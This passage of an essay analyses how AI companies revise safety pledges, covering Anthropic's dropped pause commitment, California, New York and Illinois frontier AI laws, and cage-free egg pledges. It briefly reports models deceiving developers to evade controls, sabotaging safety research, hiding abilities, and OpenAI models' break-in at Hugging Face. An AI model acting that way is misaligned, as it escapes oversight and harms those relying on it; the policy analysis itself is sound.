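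None of the four revisions that followed between April and July 2026 restored the general commitment. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the two situations, which commits it only to considering a pause.

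### The company's reasons

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it said the old policy had partly worked. The pressure to reach ASL-3 had led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. But Anthropic said three problems together had made the old approach hard to sustain: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had lost interest in safety rules, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

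Biology illustrates the uncertainty about thresholds. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it ended.

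Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND to show how demanding the strictest security would be. RAND had judged protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could reasonably decline to promise such protection by a given date on those grounds, but they are a weak reason to drop a promise to pause, since the pause was meant for the case in which Anthropic could not protect a model.

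The case for dropping the pause therefore depends mostly on rivals. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This displacement argument is plausible because several companies were close behind. But Anthropic already knew about rivals in 2023, when it refused to treat their dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Since then, it had become less hopeful that governments would act.

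Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that if crossing a threshold would force the company into a ruinous pause, its staff have a strong reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it, which makes risk assessments less honest. He thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the filters turned out to be. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, people would think it deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

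Some evidence suggests that thresholds had become a matter of judgement. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work. It conceded that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Karnofsky's argument is a reason for outsiders to distrust such a verdict from the company, but instead of removing the consequences, Anthropic could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

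### The people who had believed it

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects their complaints and the replies from Anthropic's staff.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. He pointed to an old exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the document. After version 3.0, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that the company wouldn't change them.

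Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. If he is right, the company got much of the benefit of its promise before withdrawing it.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepted part of this. He thought Habryka's example was a poor one, but agreed that much of the first version's text, and many statements by employees including himself, had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved. He called this poor judgement. He conceded that the policy had played some role in recruitment, though he thought an earlier impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI had mattered more. He denied that the company had set out to weaken regulation.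 He thought it wanted to try out commitments that governments could later make law.

Thomas's account is more convincing than a flat denial because he admits things that embarrass his employer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn". His denial is hard to reconcile with a document that no longer contained what Anthropic had once called perhaps its most notable feature.

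### Two researchers who changed their minds

Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* how their view of the rewrite changed. They were rather negative at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that broke such a commitment would face public scrutiny and perhaps government action, but they doubted that admitting to high risk in a Risk Report would provoke the same response.

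They became more positive as they studied the new policy. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. But they objected that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work, and that it could have made more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They added that if the problem could be solved only by collective action, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation. They also feared that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

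Williams and Freund say they worried less than others about losing the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to carry out a pause. Such expectations explain much of the disagreement about how much Anthropic gave up, which can persist even when people agree on every word that changed. To someone who expected no pause, version 3.0 replaced an empty promise with some useful reports, but someone who had believed the promise, and perhaps taken a job because of it, lost the policy's main protection.

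### Can a company break a conditional promise?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the pause commitment always had an exception and that the company was always free to amend the policy, so in their view it never made an unconditional promise.

A company can still break a conditional promise. Suppose a supplier promises to deliver food every Monday unless the road floods. If the road is dry and no food arrives, it has broken its promise. If it cancels all future deliveries in dry weather because it expects floods later, it has withdrawn the promise before missing a delivery, and the exception for floods doesn't excuse that.

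Anthropic's case resembles the cancellation. The company removed its commitment instead of using the escape clause, which would have required it to acknowledge the danger and press the government to act. It did not claim that a rival had triggered the clause, and it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Mowshowitz adds that the old exception applied when somebody else reached a threshold first without proper safeguards, whereas the new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to reach it.

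Anthropic's power to amend its policy is a better defence, since the company announced it on the first day. Karnofsky has also pointed out that the revision was slow and laborious, so the company could not easily change its policy on a whim. But if amending a policy can never count as going back on it, no policy that allows amendments can contain a promise. Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, and few would have taken that to include removing the central commitment.

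Anthropic reversed its commitment but had not necessarily breached it. To show a breach, critics would need evidence that the company had trained or released a model that the old rules forbade. Anthropic says it had the required safeguards in place, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this because its thresholds are hard to interpret.

### Is it better to admit that a promise won't be kept?

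Williams and Freund set out three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused when its safeguards fell behind. It could have kept it but used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They preferred the third. Mowshowitz, a much harsher critic, agreed that admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep the promise showed more integrity than silently breaking it later.

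They are right if the company had already decided not to pause. A false promise misleads employees choosing where to work and governments deciding whether they need to legislate. Once Anthropic admitted the truth, employees and governments could plan accordingly.

Withdrawing even a doubtful promise does some harm, however. While the promise stands, the company's managers don't know for certain that they will break it, and they may spend more on safeguards to avoid public embarrassment. Anthropic's account of how it came to build its filters supports this. Once a company announces that it won't pause, that pressure largely disappears. So leaving a doubtful promise in place can be better than withdrawing it if there is a real chance that the company will honour it, but worse if the company has privately given up on it.

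A company still has to answer for its original promise even if it is open about dropping it. Otherwise, a developer could make a demanding promise, enjoy the praise and the recruits for two years, and withdraw it just before it became hard to keep. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. In practice, that means giving Anthropic's next promise less weight until it has kept one that required a real sacrifice.

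### Telling a revision from a reversal

AI changes so fast that policies for it need frequent revision. Counting every edit as a broken promise would encourage companies to keep bad rules or write none. Four questions help separate ordinary revisions from reversals.

**Who gains from the change?** Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. That made management's job harder, so the change is hard to see as a retreat. Google, by deleting its weapons pledge, freed itself to take work it had ruled out. A different change to Anthropic's policy freed the company to keep training models. Anthropic argues that the public gains too, because a careful developer stays in the race, but a company's claim that loosening its own commitments is good for everyone needs outside support.

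**Is the replacement as strong as what it replaced?** Observers should compare what each version obliges the company to do. Anthropic's Risk Reports give the public specific, regular information, but they do little to restrain the company, which can report a high risk and carry on. The Roadmap has produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system for attacking its own biological-weapons filters, compared it with the efforts of outside bounty hunters, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal and judged for itself whether it had met it. Google's new principles are clearly weaker than its old ones, because they replace a list of forbidden uses with a general promise of oversight.

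A change is a reversal if the company gains from it and the replacement is weaker, however good the reasons. By this rule, Google's change in 2025 and Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment were both reversals. A single version of a policy can also weaken some commitments and strengthen others. In July 2026 Anthropic promised to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, which is weaker. In the same version it promised to disclose each redaction in the public reports, which is stronger. It makes more sense to judge these two changes separately than to give the whole version one verdict.

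**How much notice did outsiders get?** A company acting in good faith can publish a draft, point out what it intends to remove, and wait before adopting it. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length, but published the policy on the day it took effect. Thomas said staff had been able to follow discussion of something like it since January 2025, so they had about a year's warning that the public didn't get. Google gave outsiders no warning and didn't highlight what it had removed.

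**Did the change come just as the promise began to bind?** In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of people tricking a model into helping them, and that stolen copies would add little to that danger. Anthropic released version 3.0 two weeks after it reported difficulty ruling out its research threshold. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching still higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no realistic way to meet the old requirements in that time without a long pause or something close to it.

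A company that loosens a rule just before it takes effect may be acting in good faith, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule only when they first have to apply it. Anthropic had also been working on the rewrite for a year. Late changes and short notice are better evidence about a company's next promise than about its current one. If a company has twice loosened a rule as it was about to take effect, campaigners should expect it to do so again and ask for any new commitment to include a fixed period of public notice before the company can weaken it.

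## Does success require that the promise become law?

A company that promises public notice before it weakens its policy can drop that promise too. A law takes away some of this freedom. Three American states now require the largest AI developers to have frontier safety policies, which the laws call frontier AI frameworks. How much campaigners gain from such a law depends on what it stops a company from changing.

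### From company policy to statute

California's legislators acknowledged that the idea came from the companies. In SB 53, printed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that the major developers had already "voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some didn't report enough to protect the public. New York's legislators used almost the same words in their RAISE Act. The laws also ask for much of what the voluntary policies contained, such as danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and protection of model weights.

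Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter and broader bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and appointed a group of experts whose report became the basis for SB 53. Three advocacy groups, Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the new bill, and Anthropic supported it. To reduce opposition, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

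New York's law lost more of its provisions. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required a yearly independent audit and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and the audit requirement and cut the penalties by 90%, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

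Illinois then brought audits back in SB 315, enacted in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic backed it, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called the bill's audit requirements "all liability and no standards".

The main duties in all three states apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

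| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| File a disclosure statement with the state | Not required | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
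| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General only | Attorney General only |
| Required level of safety | None | None | None |

### A duty to have a policy, but not a strict one

SB 53 specifies which subjects a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to say about them. For example, the framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't specify how low they must be. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". New York asks companies to describe their approach "in detail", which may make the documents more informative but not stricter.

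The company can also change its framework. In all three states it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after it takes effect. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. The law would have allowed this even if the commitment had been part of the framework the law requires, because Anthropic published its reasons at once.

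Even so, unlike a voluntary policy, the laws make it an offence for a company not to comply with its framework while the framework is in force, and the company can face a financial penalty. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that its models' break-in at Hugging Face was none of these. State officials took the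 break-in seriously anyway. In the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (August 2026), they complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its testing environment was really isolated.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought it could help cause significant harm through hacking.

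The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, although it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, it said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and so didn't need the safeguards.

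The accusation therefore depends on what the framework required and what the model could do. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, said the relevant documents didn't look ambiguous to him. A court could settle what the framework required by reading them, but it would find the model's autonomy harder to judge because OpenAI has no definitive test for it. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

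The watchdog's point about timing is strong. A company that explains an ambiguous rule in the same report that announces a release has a strong incentive to choose the reading that permits the release. OpenAI's reading could still be right, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But if nobody can measure autonomy reliably, a careful company would apply the safeguards until it could rule that ability out.

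OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence either. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't similarly excuse a failure to comply with the framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, the company could be liable for the missing safeguards even if it honestly believed they were unnecessary. Its honesty might still reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

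The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project can't itself sue for the penalty. If the office examines such a complaint privately and drops it, the public may never learn how the office interpreted the framework.

Because of the law, OpenAI had to defend its conduct as lawful, whereas a year earlier the watchdog could only have accused it of inconsistency. In defending itself, the company publicly committed to one reading of its framework. The case doesn't yet show that the law makes companies keep their promises.

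### What a law adds

A law binds even companies that never wanted to promise anything. Campaigners could do little more than embarrass the Seoul signers that hadn't published a safety policy, but any of those companies that meets California's size thresholds now needs one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

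A law also outlasts a change of management. A new chief executive can rewrite the company's framework but can't abolish it. An employee who wants to object to a broken rule can cite the law as well as the company's promise.

California law now guarantees some of what AI companies' employees asked for in their 2024 letter. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with directors every quarter, and forbids them to stop staff from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they don't cover going to the press. Illinois passed similar protections, while New York removed its own by amendment.

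Penalties are the weakest part of all three laws. For a company that only just qualifies, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue. If following its framework meant delaying a model by three months, at the invented cost of $300 million used earlier, the company would save $299 million by breaking the framework and paying the maximum penalty for one violation. It might still comply to protect its reputation, but the fine alone would hardly deter it.

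### Could the law reward vague policies?

Suppose one company's framework promises outside evaluators 20 days with every new model, and another's promises "appropriate external testing". Both give the evaluators four days. The first company has broken the law, while the second has probably complied. A company lawyer would therefore advise replacing the 20 days with something vaguer, and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint gives lawyers another reason to advise this.

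Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project has described how little SB 53 demands. By his account, a company must in effect adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it rather than break it. Johnston was criticizing OpenAI for allegedly failing to do even this, but his description is equally a criticism of the law.

Regulators could discourage vague commitments. New York's financial regulator can write further rules under the RAISE Act, a power that California did not give its agency. A new state research centre in New York will help review the frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If the regulator used its power to require measurable thresholds, a company could no longer rely on a phrase like "appropriate testing". Illinois auditors could also point out vague language, but they mainly check whether a company has complied with the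 law, and a company can easily comply with a vague framework.

A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the legal document. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as its framework under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in the Responsible Scaling Policy without facing a penalty for non-compliance.

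A reasonable argument for having two documents is that a company that could be fined for missing any safety goal might stop announcing difficult ones. A separate voluntary policy leaves room for ambitious goals. The law still covers part of that policy, because the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a company makes them. But campaigners who win a new commitment need to ask which document it will go into, because the law doesn't require a company to keep a promise to admit evaluators if it appears only in the voluntary policy.

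### Federal law can override all three

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the White House has urged Congress to override them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) named the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. Both laws remain in force unless Congress or the courts act.

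AI companies can help write the laws that replace their promises. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

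Anthropic had supported both SB 53 and SB 315, so its draft shows that a company's support for a state law doesn't guarantee it will defend that law later. The two positions can be consistent, since a national law could cover developers across the country and let the federal government block models, a power the states lack. Whether campaigners would gain from trading state laws for a federal one depends on which state duties disappeared and whether the federal duties were at least as strong.

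States override local governments in the same way. SB 53, which campaigners welcomed as a minimum, bars California's cities from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In September 2026, Trazzi's group asked San Francisco to enforce a pause within the city, which the city probably had no power to do.

### When a law is good evidence of success

The sponsors of the RAISE Act celebrated when Governor Hochul signed it. Assemblymember Alex Bores called it "a major victory" that had "raised the floor" for AI safety laws, according to the governor's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. That was fair, because New York had previously required nothing of the kind. But any campaigner who wanted the state to keep unreasonably dangerous models off the market had lost the only clause that would have done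 so.

Legal adoption is strong evidence of success when the law makes companies do something they would otherwise avoid, they can't rewrite the duty themselves, and somebody outside the company can find and punish a breach. Illinois's audit requirement comes closest to meeting these conditions. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must see the unredacted documents and report whether the company has substantially complied, including with its own framework. The company must then publish the report with permitted redactions, so the public would see an outside auditor's answer to a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The duty to publish a framework is strong evidence only for companies that had none, which excludes Anthropic and OpenAI because they had published theirs years before.

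A law entrenches a weak promise when it makes existing practice the standard and anything stricter harder to obtain. So far, states have mostly made the requirements stricter. California gives developers 15 days to report incidents, but New York gives them 72 hours, and Illinois restored the audits that California and New York had dropped. New York Governor Hochul is also considering requiring emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Congress could end this progress by passing a federal law that copies the weakest state's rules and prohibits stronger ones.

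Success doesn't always require a law. A company can bind itself by contract, as clothing brands have done with trade unions. A voluntary promise may also be enough if keeping it costs the company little. The case for legislation is strongest for promises that become expensive to keep just when they matter, such as a promise to delay a dangerous model. None of the three states requires a developer to make that promise.

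## What happened after animal-welfare campaigns won corporate pledges?

Food companies have made thousands of voluntary pledges about how hens and chickens live, and many of the deadlines have now passed. These pledges were the leading precedent when Jamie Harris proposed corporate campaigns on AI in 2023. Each pledge came from a named company, usually had a deadline, and promised a physical change that people could count, such as hens living outside cages.

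### How campaigners won the egg pledges

Most American egg-laying hens used to live in battery cages, which leave a hen too little room to flap her wings. Lewis Bollard, who managed farm-animal grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, counted more than 300 American food companies that promised between 2015 and 2017 to stop using eggs from caged hens, mostly by 2025 (*Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?*, 2019). Their supply chains held over 240 million hens. Companies in other countries made more than 800 similar pledges. Bollard estimated that fewer than 50 full-time advocates had won the American pledges, and he put the cost to the egg industry at $7 billion to $9.5 billion.

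The groups divided the work. Compassion in World Farming mostly cooperated with companies, helping them find suppliers and giving awards to the best performers. The Humane League was readier to run public campaigns against companies that refused. A food company could therefore reach a quiet agreement with a cooperative group or wait for another group to campaign against it. Costco faced a major campaign in 2015, when 26 per cent of the eggs it sold were cage-free. By 2019, 89 per cent were.

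### From 88 per cent to 64

In 2023, AI campaigners were citing a figure that 88 per cent of companies had met their pledge deadlines. It came from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that The Humane League founded in 2016. According to Ethical Marketing News, it covered 982 pledges with deadlines up to the end of 2021, out of more than 2,300 pledges in all. The Open Wing Alliance (2023) reported 89 per cent for deadlines up to the end of 2022. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reported that, by July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2024.

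These figures exclude 2025, when more than 1,000 pledges fell due. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence on corporate campaigns, found that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 64 per cent of all pledges due by the end of 2025. For pledges due by the end of 2024, the figure was 93 per cent.

The fulfilment rate drops if the count includes pledges that aren't due yet. The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024) put the rate at 89 per cent for pledges with deadlines up to 2023, but only 1,199 companies had finished switching to cage-free eggs, out of nearly 2,600 pledges in total.

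| Pledges counted | Date of count | Number of pledges | Share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, whatever the deadline | May 2024 | Nearly 2,600 | 46% |
| Due by the end of 2024 | July 2025 | 1,147 | 92% |
| Due by the end of 2025 | February 2026 | Roughly 2,150 | 64% |
| Due in 2025 alone | February 2026 | Just over 1,000 | About a third |

The last row is an estimate. If companies fulfilled 93 per cent of the 1,147 earlier pledges, they fulfilled about 1,070. Sixty-four per cent of 2,150 is about 1,375, which leaves about 300 for 2025.

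The February count was early, because a company that met its pledge in December might not say so until its next annual report. But late reporting can't explain the whole drop, since Walmart, Kroger and Target had already admitted that they were behind. In May 2026 The Humane League (2026) was still quoting the 92 per cent figure for earlier deadlines, which was accurate but left out the year when the most companies had to meet their pledges.

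Trackers generally record a cage-free egg pledge as fulfilled only once the company announces it, so companies that say nothing are counted as not having fulfilled theirs. Some of them may have switched anyway, just as an AI developer may protect its model weights without publishing anything about it.

Extended deadlines can instead raise the fulfilment rate without freeing any more hens from cages. Suppose 100 pledges fall due and companies fulfil 64 of them. If ten of the late companies then move their deadlines to 2032, and the tracker accepts the new dates, the rate rises from 64 per cent to 71 per cent (64 out of 90). A company that deletes its pledge can raise the rate in the same way if the tracker deletes it too.

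The annual figures don't show how many companies were on time, either. The 2025 report counted pledges fulfilled up to July, so a company that missed a 2024 deadline by six months would still have counted as a success. When a reader pointed out in an online discussion that the previous year's report had stopped at April, Carley Betts, who worked on the 2025 report, replied that the later date was due to workload and that the fulfilment rate would have risen even with an April cut-off.

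### How many hens left their cages?

Counting the companies that kept their pledges gives a small café chain the same weight as Walmart. If nine restaurant chains that each use eggs from 100,000 hens keep their pledges, and a supermarket chain that sells eggs from 9 million hens does not, 90 per cent of the companies have complied but 91 per cent of the hens are still in cages. Something like this happened in the United States. Bollard cited a government estimate that retailers account for about 81 per cent of the eggs that the pledges cover, and several of the largest retailers missed their deadlines.

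The *Humane League Annual Report 2025* put the cage-free share of American hens at 46.4 per cent. Faunalytics cites an estimate that 75 per cent would have to be cage-free for companies to keep all their pledges. A decade earlier, the share was between 6 and 13 per cent, depending on the estimate, so it has risen a little over halfway to 75 per cent.

The change was much smaller than 92 per cent compliance would suggest, but still very large. Bollard and Buckland (2025) calculated in *Crunch time for cage-free* that 150 million fewer hens were in cages in the United States and Europe than ten years before. Hen-housing manufacturers told Bollard that they had almost entirely stopped selling new cages in those markets. Worldwide, however, only 16 per cent of hens are cage-free.

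Laws account for part of the shift to cage-free eggs. Ten American states have banned battery cages, the sale of eggs from them, or both. Kroger says its customers have been slow to buy cage-free eggs, but it sells only cage-free eggs in the seven states that required this in 2025. In *The impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on animal welfare standards*, Rethink Priorities tried to separate the effect of pledges from that of laws, using data from 44 countries over 13 years. On average, each additional pledge in a country was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the cage-free share (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.06). The researchers had only moderate confidence in the result.

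### Why did the supermarkets miss their deadlines?

The companies that missed their deadlines mostly blamed weak demand, high prices or short supply. Bollard and Buckland found that Target's cheapest cage-free eggs in Chicago cost $1.70 a dozen more than its cheapest caged eggs, although cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more to produce. In Michigan, where the law forbids caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for the same price as caged eggs in Chicago.

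Supermarkets were probably charging extra because some shoppers would pay it. If so, a supermarket that stops selling caged eggs loses some of this profit as well as paying the extra 19 cents, so keeping its promise costs more than the farm figures alone would indicate. That doesn't excuse the supermarkets, which had promised to stop selling caged eggs whether or not customers asked them to.

Supply shortages are a weaker excuse. In a survey of large American egg producers, 49 per cent expected no shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026, and nearly all the rest expected only brief ones. Chick-fil-A cited bird flu when it called its 2026 deadline "uncertain". But Tasting Table's *Chick-Fil-A Is Breaking Its Promise To Only Use Cage-Free Eggs By 2026* noted that caged hens made up about 75 per cent of the birds lost in recent years, though only about 55 per cent of all hens were caged.

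### Global promises that stopped at the West

Many multinationals promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide but did so mainly in Europe and North America. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), which carried a statement from campaigners, named ten companies that had promised to switch worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels complied with its pledge, but that none in Greater China did.

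The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever, among other companies, in its August 2025 report. By November 2026, Unilever had said it would drop its goal of going fully cage-free worldwide. It had reached 100 per cent in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7 per cent. Kraft Heinz's September 2026 policy commits it to cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Sodexo gave itself until as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing.

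Companies can mean different things when they say they have fulfilled a pledge. In 2026 the airport retailer Lagardère Travel Retail announced that it had reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs worldwide. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) reports that in Asia the company bought cage-free eggs for 62 per cent of its supply and credits for the rest, which means it paid for cage-free production elsewhere to offset the caged eggs it still used. Lagardère disclosed this, and the credits may help just as many hens, but customers in its Asian shops could still be eating caged eggs.

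### The chicken pledges

After the egg pledges, campaigners sought a more demanding pledge for broilers (chickens raised for meat), called the Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016. Companies that sign it promise to give the birds more space and better housing, slaughter them more humanely, use slower-growing breeds, and have an outside body verify compliance. The breed requirement has met the most resistance, because slower-growing birds need more feed, water and land.

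By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 6 per cent of the chicken pledges due by the end of 2025, compared with 64 per cent for eggs. The chicken figure was 35 per cent in Europe and 1 per cent in North America. Another 76 per cent of the companies with chicken pledges due had published nothing about their progress. Leaving these companies out raises the chicken rate to about 25 per cent, which is still far below the rate for eggs.

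More than 350 further chicken pledges were due in 2026, and some of the best-known signers left before the deadline. KFC had already said it would miss the date for changing breeds because producers weren't switching, according to Ethical Marketing News' *Countdown to 2026*. In February 2026, eight British businesses that owned or franchised 18 chains, including KFC, Burger King and Nando's, withdrew from the commitment (Ellichipuram, 2026, *KFC, Nando's and other chains withdraw from UK chicken welfare pledge*).

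The eight set up a replacement, the Sustainable Chicken Forum. They said it would improve welfare while considering environmental concerns and supply pressure, according to Nation.Cymru's *Animal welfare row erupts as major food firms exit science-backed chicken pledge*. The forum doesn't require slower-growing breeds, which World Animal Protection's *18 companies drop the Better Chicken Commitment* called the most important measure for the birds.

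The environmental argument has some force, because slower-growing breeds do need more land and feed, but the companies knew this when they signed. Those that wanted to change breeds but needed more time also had an alternative to leaving. Three animal charities said in an open letter, quoted by Public Sector Catering, that companies struggling with the 2026 deadline could have an extension.

### What the difference between eggs and chicken shows

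Cost may explain the difference, but the percentage increases alone don't show this because their ranges overlap. Faunalytics reports that chicken costs 6 to 22 per cent more to produce under the commitment, while cage-free housing costs at least 8 to 19 per cent more than cages.

The amount of the product a company buys probably matters more. Eggs are a minor ingredient for most restaurant chains, but KFC and Nando's mainly sell chicken. The retail price difference is also larger for chicken. In the Netherlands, breast meat from slower-growing chickens costs $1.02 to $2.06 more per pound than ordinary breast meat, while cage-free eggs in the United States cost 21 to 23 cents more per dozen. The chicken pledge is also newer and requires several changes at once, so some of the gap in compliance might close with time. The Dutch industry has already met a stricter standard, which Faunalytics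 attributes to cooperation along the whole supply chain.

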